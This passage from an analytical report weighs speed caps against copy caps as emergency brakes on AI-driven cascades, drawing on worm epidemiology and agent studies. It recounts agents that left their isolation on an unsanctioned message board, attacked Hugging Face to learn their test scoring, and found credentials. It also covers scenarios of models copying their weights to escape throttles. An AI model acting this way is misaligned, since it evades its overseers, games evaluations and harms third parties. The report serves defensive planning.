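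However, an agent that runs out of tokens doesn't always fail. AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger budgets than testers normally allow, and found that the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5 points per doubling. At that rate, cutting the budget from 50 million tokens to 5 million would lower the success rate from 30% to about 12%, so a 90% cut in tokens would prevent only about 60% of the successes.

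*Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of attacking and defending agents, found a similar pattern with money. The cheap Chinese model DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86.4% of a set of 39 hacking challenges with a spending limit of $2.10 per challenge, and would have solved 76.1% with a limit of $0.80. Cutting the budget by more than half would therefore have reduced its successes by only about 12%.

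Small token budgets limit models most on long tasks. AISI estimates that with 50 million tokens per task, the best models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a human expert about 14 hours. With 2.5 million tokens, they reach that success rate only on tasks of up to about two hours. Cutting tokens twentyfold shortens the tasks they can complete this reliably about sevenfold, which would still rule out an attack like The Last Ones.

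Another AISI result suggests the opposite. AISI's collection of hacking tasks includes six that it estimates would take an expert more than eight hours. With only 2.5 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview solved all six every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. These results seem inconsistent with an 80% horizon of two hours, probably because the horizon comes from a curve fitted to many tasks, only six of which are this long. They show that a lower token limit may not reduce a model's success rate on tasks well within its ability.

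McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined how much the benefit of extra tokens varies between subjects. They tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks, with five attempts at each task. On a set of research-level mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points. On difficult medical questions, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million added 0.3 percentage points. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and help little when feedback is weak.

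Some harms other than hacking may need little computation. An agent that gives dangerous advice or writes a misleading message can't easily check whether the advice or message worked, so it may do about as well with a few thousand tokens as with a few million. A throttle would reduce the number of messages it sends without making each one much worse. The evidence for this is indirect, because McFadyen and colleagues tested medical knowledge, not deception.

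Defenders may not lose much from smaller inference budgets. *Beyond Success Rate* also had agents investigate a recorded security incident using the logs. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's budget for each question raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, and the strongest models came close to their best scores within about 20 tool calls. If that held in real emergencies, slowing everyone would reduce attackers' successes more than defenders'. But the incident is an old public exercise, and some models could answer questions about it without looking at the logs. Wijk and colleagues needed $400,000 worth of inference to study the attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that real investigations can need much more inference.

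Blocking can achieve more than slowing. In the same test, Claude Fable 5 refused in all 117 of its attempts at the hacking challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused in 90.6% and succeeded in 9.4%. No budget cut in these studies affected a capable model nearly as much. But refusals only help when the safeguards detect that the work is harmful, and they also hindered Hugging Face's own investigators.

### Cheaper and weaker models

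An attacker who can't get enough tokens from a leading model might use a cheaper one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares older Anthropic models with two Chinese models that anyone can download. The cost of a 100-million-token attempt to attack a simulated network differed greatly between models.

| Model | Cost of 100 million tokens |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 |
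| GLM-5.2 | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |

On short tasks that test one skill, the cheaper models did well. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6 from February, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on long intrusions. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of The Last Ones, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model from 2025. AISI doesn't know whether the two models lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or couldn't keep a long plan going.

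So a throttle that forced an attacker to switch to a weaker model would prevent some long intrusions but few short attacks. This supports Ma and colleagues, who count such a switch as a success, though the benefit probably won't last. AISI estimates that the best downloadable models are four to seven months behind the leading ones. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects downloadable models with hacking skills comparable to Astra's during 2027.

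### The tokens needed keep falling

A given attack also needs less computation as models improve. CryptoSlate reported that the tokens needed for a successful attack on a smart contract had fallen by more than 70% in six months. If that continued, an attack would need a tenth as many tokens after about a year. An attack slowed tenfold by a fixed limit today would then run as fast under that limit as it does now without one.

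Zero Energy gives a more recent comparison. About three months after GPT-6 Astra came out, GPT-6.2 Astra did the same job in 36% of the time and at 39% of the cost.

An emergency throttle that cuts speed by a set proportion also becomes less useful as attacks get faster. It adds *f*(*k* − 1)*T* hours, where *T* is the time the attack takes at full speed. With an inference share (*f*) of 0.5, a tenfold slowdown (*k* = 10) from the start would have added 192 hours to GPT-6 Astra's median run but only 69 to GPT-6.2 Astra's. Even 69 hours is nearly three days, enough for most of the human responses to the Hugging Face attack.

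The computation needed has fallen unevenly, and not for every task. According to AISI, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models used fewer tokens on four of six sets of tasks, with some of the clearest gains in hacking. They found larger and more consistent improvements in how many tasks a model could solve and how reliably it solved them. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy fit this finding, since the later models gained an ability that it didn't show in any attempt.

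This second kind of progress may be the bigger problem for anyone designing a throttle. As harmful actions come to need less computation, the delay shrinks gradually, and regulators can tighten the limit to compensate. But a new ability can make possible an attack that nobody had planned for, using no more computation than the existing limit allows.

### Code that runs without the model

An agent may have no more work to do after writing and starting a program. The program runs on ordinary computers without calling the AI model, so its inference share is zero and its stretch factor is 1, no matter how much inference is slowed. Shutting down the model wouldn't stop the program either.

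The Slammer worm shows how fast a small program can spread. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anybody's help. Slammer began spreading on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software, and it was only 376 bytes long, shorter than this paragraph. David Moore, Vern Paxson and colleagues measured the outbreak in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003). The number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, and within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines. It infected at least 75,000 in all. It carried no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

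A person wrote the Slammer worm long before AI agents existed. An AI model could write a program of that size in well under a thousand tokens, so a tenfold throttle would delay the writing by about two minutes. Once the program was written, speed caps would make no difference. OpenAI's Control Room can stop a research job within 35 seconds, but stopping the job wouldn't stop the worm. At Slammer's early pace, the number of infected machines would also grow about 17-fold in those 35 seconds.

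Most of the work on a program like this comes before launch, in finding a flaw and testing the code. Slammer's author didn't have to search for a flaw, because Microsoft had published a fix for one about six months earlier and many companies hadn't installed it. An agent that used a known flaw could also skip the search and save those tokens. So following the National Cyber Security Centre's advice to fix flaws within hours rather than days may do more against launched code than any limit on inference.

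A fixed program like Slammer can't try something else when an attack fails, and Slammer could spread so widely only because all its targets had the same flaw. Company networks differ from one another much more than those targets did. In the Zero Energy test, the agents had to form hypotheses, run experiments and repair their own tools, which a fixed program can't do. An attack that needs this kind of adaptation has to keep querying a model, and a throttle slows each query.

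## Slower copies or fewer copies

An operator running a thousand copies of a system can cut its computation by 90% by slowing every copy to a tenth of its speed or by shutting down nine hundred of them. Which option delays a harmful process more depends mostly on how much of the work the copies can do in parallel. Extra copies do little to speed up an intrusion in which each step needs the result of the one before, but copies that check thousands of separate programs for flaws can divide the work almost perfectly.

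### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl described this limit in 1967. Suppose one copy at full speed would need one unit of time for a whole job. A fraction *s* of the job, called the serial fraction, has to happen in order, so only one copy at a time can work on it. *N* copies can share the rest equally. If each copy runs at speed *v*, where 1 is full speed, the job takes

time = (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)/*v*.

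Running fewer copies lengthens only the work that can be divided among them, while slowing the copies lengthens all of it. For example, if a job would take one copy 1,000 hours and a tenth of the work is serial, a thousand copies would need 100.9 hours, with 100 spent on the serial part and 0.9 on the rest. A hundred copies would need 109 hours, and a thousand copies at a tenth of the speed would need 1,009. Cutting the number to a hundred mostly removes idle copies, because 999 of the thousand have nothing to do during the serial part.

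The table shows how many times longer the job takes than it did with a thousand copies at full speed.

| Serial fraction (*s*) | 100 copies, full speed | 1,000 copies, a tenth of the speed | 10,000 copies, a tenth of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 10 | 9.9 |
| 0.01 | 1.8 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

If the number of copies stays fixed, a speed cap always delays the job at least as much as a copy cap of the same size. In the last column, the system starts ten times as many copies to make up for the lost speed. This recovers almost none of the loss if a tenth of the work is serial, and all of it if none of the work is serial.

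A cap on total tokens per second works much like a cap on the number of copies. In the serial part of the work, a single copy running at 50 tokens a second is far below a limit of 5,000, so it runs at full speed. The limit only matters once many copies work together.

Agents also spend time waiting for web pages, programs and people, which Amdahl's formula leaves out. This waiting weakens a speed cap, as the stretch factor shows. It can weaken a copy cap even more if the operator counts only the copies generating tokens at a given moment. If a thousand agents each spend a tenth of their time generating tokens, about a hundred are doing so at once, so a cap of a hundred would barely slow them.

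### Why a speed cap can leave room for more copies

A chip that runs a language model usually serves many requests in a batch, writing one token for each of them at every step. *GPU-to-Grid* (2026) gives total tokens per second as the batch size divided by the time between one token and the next. A bigger batch makes each step longer, so every request slows down. But the chip has to load the model's weights from memory at each step anyway, and *SiFAR* (2026) notes that a bigger batch spreads this work over more tokens.

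*SLIM* (2026) found that, on four small models, total output at first rose almost in proportion to the number of requests, then levelled off well before the chip ran out of memory, while each request kept getting slower. The table uses an illustrative chip on which each step takes 10 milliseconds plus 0.1 milliseconds per request.

| Requests at once | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total |
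|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 900 | 10 | 9,000 |
| 1,900 | 5 | 9,500 |

Slowing each request from 50 tokens a second to 5 would let this chip serve 19 times as many requests at once and produce nearly twice as many tokens in total. A speed cap with no limit on copies could therefore increase the total computation available to a misaligned system.

Real chips show the same pattern. *InferenceX, explained*, by the AI company Morph, cites benchmark runs of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on Nvidia's B300 chips. With a single stream of work, the model wrote 220 tokens a second. When each user got 50 tokens a second, each chip handled 6,083 tokens a second. The 6,083 figure may include tokens the model read as well as those it wrote, which would exaggerate the gain.

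To continue a long task, a chip has to keep a record of what the model has already read, and *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) points out that these records restrict how many users the hardware can serve at once. When the chip's fast memory fills up, the system has to delete records or move them to slower memory. Agents with long histories would fill that memory sooner than people asking short questions, so the number of extra copies would probably be smaller than for the illustrative chip.

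Providers avoid the largest batches mainly because customers want quick answers. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) puts typical targets for interactive services at 50 to 100 milliseconds per token, or 10 to 20 tokens a second, and calls the resulting loss of total output a "human tax". Some customers want much faster service, and according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026), the sale of premium fast modes has led OpenAI and other developers to evaluate chips built for very high speed per user. A speed cap would end that premium business, but providers could recover part of the loss by serving more customers on the same chips, which they could not do under a copy cap.

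Throttling the chip itself avoids most of this problem. If a throttle like the one Ma and colleagues simulated made every step on the illustrative chip five times longer, a batch of 100 would produce 1,000 tokens a second instead of 5,000. Raising the batch to 900 would increase output to only 1,800, and no batch size could push it past 2,000. Running more copies could not make up for the slowdown, because the chip's total output would fall along with the speed of each copy.

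Most limits that AI companies already enforce cap total usage. According to Ansari, Anthropic limits each organisation's requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute for each class of model. OpenAI has six kinds of limit, including tokens per minute and per day, and refuses further requests once a customer reaches any of them. Providers could lower these limits quickly in an emergency. A customer's agents would probably respond by running fewer copies at full speed, so serial work would barely slow down.

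### What extra agents add

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues tested Amdahl's law on AI agents in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026). They timed teams of one to five copies of the same model on 20 programming subtasks. In the most divisible version, 18 subtasks were independent. In a mixed version, 10 formed a chain, and in the most serial version, 16 depended on one another. The researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, so the agents needed little coordination.

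Teams gained most on the divisible jobs and almost nothing on the serial ones. The typical speed-up on the divisible jobs was 2.19 times, well below the Amdahl's law limit of 3.6 times for a team of five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the limit, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell short of it.

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) accounts for this kind of shortfall by multiplying the number of agents by an efficiency factor below 1. The effect of a copy cap then depends on whether efficiency changes with team size. Suppose the serial fraction is 0.01 and an operator cuts a thousand copies to a hundred. If efficiency is 0.5 at both sizes, the job takes 2.5 times as long, compared with 1.8 times if the copies were perfectly efficient. If larger teams waste more effort, with an efficiency of 0.1 for a thousand copies and 0.5 for a hundred, the job takes only 1.5 times as long.

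Large teams do seem to waste more computation. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that token use grew with the square of the number of agents, while performance rose at first and then fell as agents were added. On logic problems, the older model Llama-3.1-70B got worse from the start, and its accuracy was about 27% lower with eight agents than with one. A moderate cap on copies could therefore make an overcrowded team work better.

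*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, tests whether a team of agents gets more done than one agent with the same total computation. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team, using up to nine models from three companies and six sets of tasks, 260 combinations in all. The table gives the change in success rate from the single agent to the worst and the best kind of team.

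| Kind of task | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office work | −11% | +6% |
| System administration | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

In the financial tasks, different agents could study the news, the company's filings and its operations at the same time. Many Minecraft tasks took only a few steps, each dependent on the last, and teams used up their tokens discussing them. Using a team rarely helped when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. These were small teams of 2025 models, and the software and system administration results rest on only 20 tasks for each combination.

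Other researchers doubt many of the reported gains from teamwork. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, points out that evaluations often compare a team with one quick attempt by a single agent, which gives the team more computation. In the nine studies he audited, teams beat one quick attempt in 123 paired comparisons, but 53 of those wins disappeared when the single model could also make several attempts and pick the most common answer. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that single agents matched or beat teams on multi-step reasoning questions when both used the same number of thinking tokens.

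Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proves that messages between agents add information only when the agents know different things, although the extra thinking may still be useful when they all start with the same information. In his example, three agents each hold one random bit and the answer depends on all three, so two agents together know no more about the answer than one does. Agents that explore different parts of a computer network also know different things, which makes teams more useful for intrusions than the question-and-answer tests suggest.

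Long chains of dependent steps can also benefit from many copies working one after another. A single agent's performance tends to decline as its history grows, but each handover to a fresh agent loses some information. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) measured both losses on an accounting task and used them to predict how long a chain must be for a series of agents doing five steps each to outperform a single agent. It also describes a system that completed a million-step task without an error by splitting it into single steps. Such a chain may use thousands of copies, but only a few run at any moment, so a cap on simultaneous copies would hardly affect it, while a speed cap would slow every step.

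### Getting the best result by a deadline

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed job that somebody wants finished sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts it with Gustafson's law, which describes people using extra processors to do more work in the same time. Gustafson's law fits the false freight bookings better, because the harm is the number of bookings and doesn't depend on finishing a job. A thousand copies running at a tenth of full speed would make as many bookings an hour as a hundred at full speed, so capping speed or capping the number of copies would prevent the same amount of harm, as long as nobody adds copies.

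Searching for a good solution is different again, because only the best attempt counts. Wang, Chen and colleagues studied this in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) by running up to 100 agents for 12 hours on each of 12 long tasks, including machine learning, formal mathematics and attacks on a web browser. Most runs used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model. An automatic scorer rated every attempt.

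In one of their comparisons, a single agent working on a machine-learning task averaged 52.0 points after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Two agents that shared notes for six hours used as much computation as one agent working for twelve, and scored about five points higher. If the agents spend negligible time waiting, two copies at half speed would do as much in twelve hours as those two did in six, and would beat one copy at full speed over the same period. Amdahl's law predicts that the single fast copy would always do at least as well. That prediction fails here because an agent that has settled on an approach gains little from more time, while a second agent may try something better.

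So cutting copies can hurt a system more than slowing them when a search has a deadline. The effect was small, though, and Wang and colleagues tested it this way on only one task.

Extra copies also bring diminishing returns. When the agents worked separately, the first 20 achieved between 60% and 94% of the improvement that about 100 achieved, depending on the task. Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. If scores follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the best of *N* separate attempts is roughly

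*μ* + *σ*√(2 ln *N*).

Reducing the number of copies from a thousand to a hundred shrinks the second term by less than a fifth. Capping the number of copies would do little against a search where a typical copy already gets close to what the attacker needs.

Copies matter much more where single agents rarely succeed. On a hard mathematical proof, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0 out of 100 on average, and the best of ten teams of ten scored 54.8. On the browser attack, one agent averaged 3.75 on a 16-point scale and one team of ten averaged 5.40. With 100 agents in total, teams of ten beat separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. A single team of 100 did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it, and worse than a single team of 64.

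An operator can't predict the effect of a copy cap from the number of copies alone. Cutting ten teams of ten to one team leaves ten copies that still work well together. Leaving ten isolated copies would reduce the system's abilities more, but the operator would have to keep them from communicating.

### The agents' message board

OpenAI intended to keep its ExploitGym agents isolated, but the agents got around this. It launched tens of thousands of them in July. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 used an unsanctioned message board between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

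Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board. On 11 July, when one agent confirmed a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%.

Much of what happened depended on agents building on each other's discoveries. At about 08:00 on 9 July, one agent suggested looking for Hugging Face credentials. Another found two working sets at around 09:40 the next day and posted them. The agent that had started the board also handed its notes to a newcomer with a much larger budget, and the newcomer then coordinated hundreds of others. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board.

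Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some information was available only after an agent had finished its task and could no longer use it. Agents near the end of their budgets agreed to risk failing so that others could learn from the result, which a single copy could not have done however fast or long it ran.

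The agents also wasted effort by duplicating each other's work, overwriting shared files and sometimes ignoring requests to wait. Wijk and colleagues warn that the AI agents they used for their analysis may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the activity was. They also had no comparison group of similar agents without a message board, so they judged what a lone agent could do without measuring it.

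Caps would have affected the stages of the attack differently. The chance of finding a stray credential depends on the number of tries. If, for illustration, each copy has a 0.1% chance of finding one in a day, 1,200 copies have a 70% chance that at least one succeeds, and 120 copies have an 11% chance. If copies running at a tenth of the speed each have a tenth of the chance, 1,200 slow copies also have an 11% chance, so limiting speed and limiting the number of copies work equally well at this stage.

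The later steps, from running code on one server to controlling several clusters, depended more on one another, so a speed cap would have slowed them more than a copy cap would. Blocking the board might have done more than either cap, because each agent would have had to find its own way in.

### When many runs ended at once

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, and most of it had died down by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. This looks like an accidental test of a copy cap, and it might suggest that removing copies can stop a coordinated attack without slowing inference.

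The fall in activity after some runs ended is weak evidence about the effect of having fewer copies, because whatever stopped those runs may also have disrupted the agents that remained. Wijk and colleagues don't know why the runs ended. They suspect that an outside process killed them, because two batches of agents with different start times stopped together and nobody on the board had mentioned a shared deadline.

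The agents also had less reason to continue the attack. They had attacked Hugging Face to learn how OpenAI would score their tests, but had found little that helped. The newcomer that coordinated much of the other work was looking for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the tests, and seemed to give up on the attack when agents reported none. Activity would probably have fallen somewhat even if every run had continued.

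The loss also included the coordinators. A copy cap that removed agents at random might have left several coordinators running, and the survivors could have reorganised. The agents already had access to much of Hugging Face's infrastructure by then, so the stop came too late to show whether fewer copies could have prevented that access.

Removing copies doesn't remove what they wrote down. After 13 July a later group of agents found the board again and adopted a message-signing method that the earlier agents had invented. An operator who caps or stops copies should therefore also save the contents of any storage they share as evidence, then clear or lock it.

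### Matching the cap to the work

The best cap depends on how the harmful work is organised:

| Kind of work | Speed cap | Copy cap |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of dependent steps, such as an intrusion by a single agent | Strong | Almost useless |
| A relay of fresh agents along one chain | Strong | Almost useless |
| Many independent checks, such as a search for flaws in thousands of contracts | Strong only if the number of copies is fixed | Strong |
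| A search in which copies try different approaches by a deadline | Moderate | Moderate, stronger if the copies cannot communicate |
| Many small harmful acts, such as false bookings | Strong only if the number of copies is fixed | Strong |
| Work that mostly waits for outside events | Weak | Weak |

People dealing with a possible cascade often won't know whether the work under way divides easily among copies. The safest choice is then to hold the number of copies at its current level and slow all of them. In Amdahl's model, slowing every copy tenfold makes the work take ten times as long whatever the serial fraction, and it cuts computation by 90%, the same as removing 90% of the copies. Cutting the number of copies as well makes sense mainly for work that divides easily, where a tenfold cut in both speed and copies would make the job take a hundred times as long.

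Limiting the number of copies is easiest when one organisation runs them. OpenAI decided how many ExploitGym agents to launch and could have set a standing limit beforehand. A provider whose customers run the agents receives requests from many accounts and can't easily tell which belong to the same system. In the freight example, several hundred firms might each run a handful of agents. A limit of ten copies per customer would affect none of them, but a speed cap would slow them all.

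The two caps would also inconvenience different people. Someone chatting with a model would hardly notice if it wrote at seven tokens a second, about as fast as people read, unless it reasoned first. At that speed, 2,000 tokens of reasoning would take nearly five minutes, instead of half a minute at 70 tokens a second. A copy cap would make some customers wait or turn them away, but those who got a place would have normal service. A hospital that depends on a few urgent answers might prefer a guaranteed place at full speed.

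## Which cascades a throttle could interrupt

In a cascade, the number of agents, machines or failures involved keeps growing. A throttle helps only if it slows whatever causes that growth, and the cause may have little to do with inference.

### How long growth takes

If the number of misbehaving agents doubles every *d* hours, going from *N*₁ to *N*₂ agents takes

*T* = *d* × log₂(*N*₂/*N*₁) hours.

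Suppose 50 agents are misbehaving and their number doubles every six hours. A thousandfold increase takes just under ten doublings, so there would be 50,000 after about 60 hours. A speed cap with a stretch factor (*S*) of 4 would lengthen the doubling time to 24 hours, so reaching 50,000 would take about 240 hours. A copy cap could hold the number at 50, but those agents would continue to do harm at a steady rate.

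The table compares the two caps by how much work the agents get done, in hours of work by one agent at full speed.

| | Agents after 60 hours | Work done by then | Agents after 240 hours | Work done by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No throttle | 51,000 | 443,000 hours | – | – |
| Speed cap, *S* = 4 | 280 | 2,000 hours | 51,000 | 443,000 hours |
| Copy cap at 50 | 50 | 3,000 hours | 50 | 12,000 hours |

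The speed cap does slightly better for the first 80 hours because it also slows the original 50 agents. But it only delays their work, and by the tenth day the agents have done the same amount as they would have done in 60 hours without it. The copy cap has prevented 97% of that work.

A speed cap gains people less time if the alarm comes late. In this example, the cap adds 18 hours to each remaining doubling, so it delays growth to 50,000 agents by about 180 hours if people impose it at 50 agents, but by only about 60 if they impose it at 5,000.

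Real cascades slow down when they run out of new agents or machines to reach. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, model a computer worm with an equation from epidemiology:

d*i*/d*t* = *βi*(1 − *i*).

Here *i* is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and *β* is the number of new machines that each infected one reaches per hour at the start. While *i* is small, the number of infected machines doubles every 0.69/*β* hours. Slowing every machine by the same factor divides *β* by that factor, so the worm takes proportionally longer to spread but eventually infects the same share of machines.

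Early chance events also affect how fast a cascade spreads. Moore and colleagues ran 100 simulations of a worm like Code-Red, which infected almost 360,000 computers in 14 hours in July 2001. After four hours the simulated worm had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, but more than 80% in the worst 5% of runs, because it happened to find a few vulnerable machines sooner at the start. People who plan a throttle around the average cascade would often have less time than they expected.

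### When a slowdown can end a cascade

A speed cap can stop a cascade, not just delay it, if people are also removing agents from it. Suppose recruitment adds 12% to the number of misbehaving agents each hour, while responders find and stop 4%. The number then grows by about 8% an hour and doubles about every nine hours. A fourfold slowdown cuts recruitment to 3% an hour, which is less than the 4% removed, so the cascade shrinks. In general, a throttle ends this kind of growth when the slowdown factor *S* is larger than the recruitment rate divided by the removal rate, which here is 3.

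This works only if the responders keep their pace, so the throttle would have to exempt any AI models they rely on.

Computer worms have usually been far above this threshold. Moore and colleagues point out that worms spread automatically, much faster than people can clean up after them. After Code-Red, most owners took 16 days to fix the flaw, and thousands still hadn't done so six weeks later. Based on the simulation's figures, each infected computer initially infected about three others an hour. If half the owners had repaired their machines within 16 days, the worm would have had to spread about 1,700 times more slowly for repairs to overtake it.

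An AI company with a tool like OpenAI's Control Room can stop its own agents much faster than thousands of separate owners can repair their machines. Finding out which jobs to stop takes longer, and a modest slowdown could help responders catch up.

### What sets the pace

The table judges how well each cap would work against six kinds of cascade.

| Kind of cascade | What mainly sets its pace | Speed cap | Copy cap |
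|---|---|---|---|
| Agents recruit other agents by message | Reading and writing messages | Strong | Limits how many can join, but not how fast |
| Agents copy themselves onto new machines | Breaking into machines, then moving files | Strong until the weights leave the provider, then useless | Strong until the weights leave the provider, then useless |
| AI research speeds up AI research | Experiments and the months between models | Weak in an emergency | Weak in an emergency |
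| Automated services react to one another | The services' response times | Strong if they run on AI models, with side effects | Weak |
| Launched code or physical breakdown | Networks and machinery | Useless | Useless |
| Panic or deadlock among people | News, phone calls and decisions | Weak, possibly harmful | Weak, possibly harmful |

### Agents that recruit agents

In July, the number of OpenAI's agents posting on their message board grew from one to 53 in three hours, or one doubling every 31 minutes if growth was steady. The agents had to read the board, decide what to do and write a reply, and most of that is inference. With an inference share of 0.9, a tenfold speed cap would have lengthened the doubling time to nearly five hours.

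A copy cap would have done much less at that point. Recruits are agents that someone has already launched for another purpose, so freezing the total number of copies would not have stopped the board from gaining members. In the growth model, the copy cap works because it limits the misbehaving agents, but an operator who could identify those agents could stop them directly.

In 2002 Williamson, then at HP's laboratory in Bristol, proposed a more precise throttle for worms, which limits only the rate of connections to new machines. He had observed that an infected computer tries to connect to as many different machines as it can, while a healthy one connects to fewer and mostly returns to machines it contacted recently. Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues, in *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses*, give the example of the Nimda worm, which tried about 400 new machines a second,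 while ordinary computers contacted no more than about one new web server a second. Limiting every computer to one new machine a second would have slowed Nimda by a factor of 400, so a spread that took a day would have taken more than a year, and ordinary users would hardly have noticed the limit.

Balthrop and colleagues suggest using such limits against any cascading failure that moves faster than people can respond. The equivalent for AI agents would be an hourly cap on how many unfamiliar agents each one could message. It would not slow ordinary work, so a provider could keep it in force permanently.

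A cap on messages works only if normal behaviour looks different from a cascade, a condition that Balthrop and colleagues also set for computer networks. In the freight example, an agent that asks 200 warehouses for space in an afternoon is doing its job, but it looks much like an agent spreading a bad idea. A message board causes a different problem, because an agent can post once and reach everyone who reads it. The cap would have to count readers as well as messages sent.

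A limit on the total number of contacts can end an outbreak, which a limit on their rate cannot. Code-Red picked addresses at random from about 4.3 billion, of which about 360,000 belonged to vulnerable machines. If each computer could have contacted at most 10,000 new addresses before somebody checked it, each infected machine would have infected 0.84 others on average, and an outbreak that began on ten machines would have died out at about 60. The same limit would not stop agents that know whom to contact. On the July message board, one agent's discovery drew most of the others into the attack, so a few contacts per agent would have been enough to keep it spreading.

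Removing the best-connected participants is another option, but its effectiveness depends on the network. Balthrop and colleagues report that protecting the roughly 10% of users with the most connections would stop an email virus that spreads through address books. Stopping a virus that spreads among people who have recently exchanged email would require protecting 87%. In a network where every computer can reach every other, all are equally connected, so there are no obvious ones to remove. A message board open to all agents is closer to that last case, although a few coordinators did much of the organising in July.

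Slow cascades may also escape notice. Ganesh, Gunawardena and colleagues (2006) point out in *Efficient quarantining of scanning worms* that methods that catch fast worms by their suspicious behaviour can miss worms that spread less aggressively. A speed cap would slow every agent, including those a monitor looks for by their rate of activity, so an operator who imposes one should lower the monitor's alarm thresholds in proportion.

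### Agents that copy themselves

An agent can spread to a new machine by installing its harness, the program that calls the model, while the model stays where it was. It can also take the model's weights and run the model itself.

A provider can throttle copies of the first kind no matter how many there are. In the July attack, OpenAI could have slowed every agent, including those running code on Hugging Face's servers.

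Copying a model's weights to other hardware removes the throttle. For example, if the weights take up a terabyte, a connection of one gigabit per second moves them in about 2.2 hours, however slowly the model generates text. The new copy and any copies made from it run at whatever speed their hardware allows.

The controlled tests in which models tried to copy themselves to outside servers covered only one step in a cycle. To keep multiplying, a copy also has to find machines powerful enough to run it, get into them, stay there unnoticed and repeat the cycle. Tests of individual steps are weak evidence of how fast the whole cycle would run.

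Suppose each break-in takes 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median on AISI's hardened network, and everything else takes no time. If each copy produced one more copy per break-in, 50 copies would become 50,000 in about 154 hours. If each break-in yielded enough hardware for ten new copies, the number would grow elevenfold per cycle and reach 50,000 in about 44 hours. The amount of hardware each break-in yields therefore matters as much as the agent's speed. AI chips are concentrated in relatively few places, so watching those places closely could reduce growth more than slowing the model does.

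Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", the short period after a capable system begins operating independently but before it has set up backups. During this period it still depends on computers that people can identify. A throttle at the provider would lengthen the window if the system still got its inference there. If the operator was confident in the diagnosis, stopping inference entirely would be better than slowing it.

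After the window closes, Gruetzemacher's scenarios become much harder to deal with. In one, a swarm of fairly weak but adaptive agents replicates widely across cloud services and consumer devices. In another, a system hides pieces of its weights on many personal devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system when people relax their emergency measures. Gruetzemacher admits that running a model this way might take far too much computation and cause enormous delays. The scenario is still a reason to search for stored copies before lifting a throttle.

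### AI research that speeds up AI research

AI companies use AI agents to do some of the research for their next models. If better models speed up research enough, the research produces still better models sooner, and progress could accelerate without additional people or chips. This would become a misaligned cascade if the agents passed their faults on to the models they helped build.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when the loop would sustain itself. They multiply three quantities:

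- how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort, which they put at about 1;
- how much a more capable model raises research effort;
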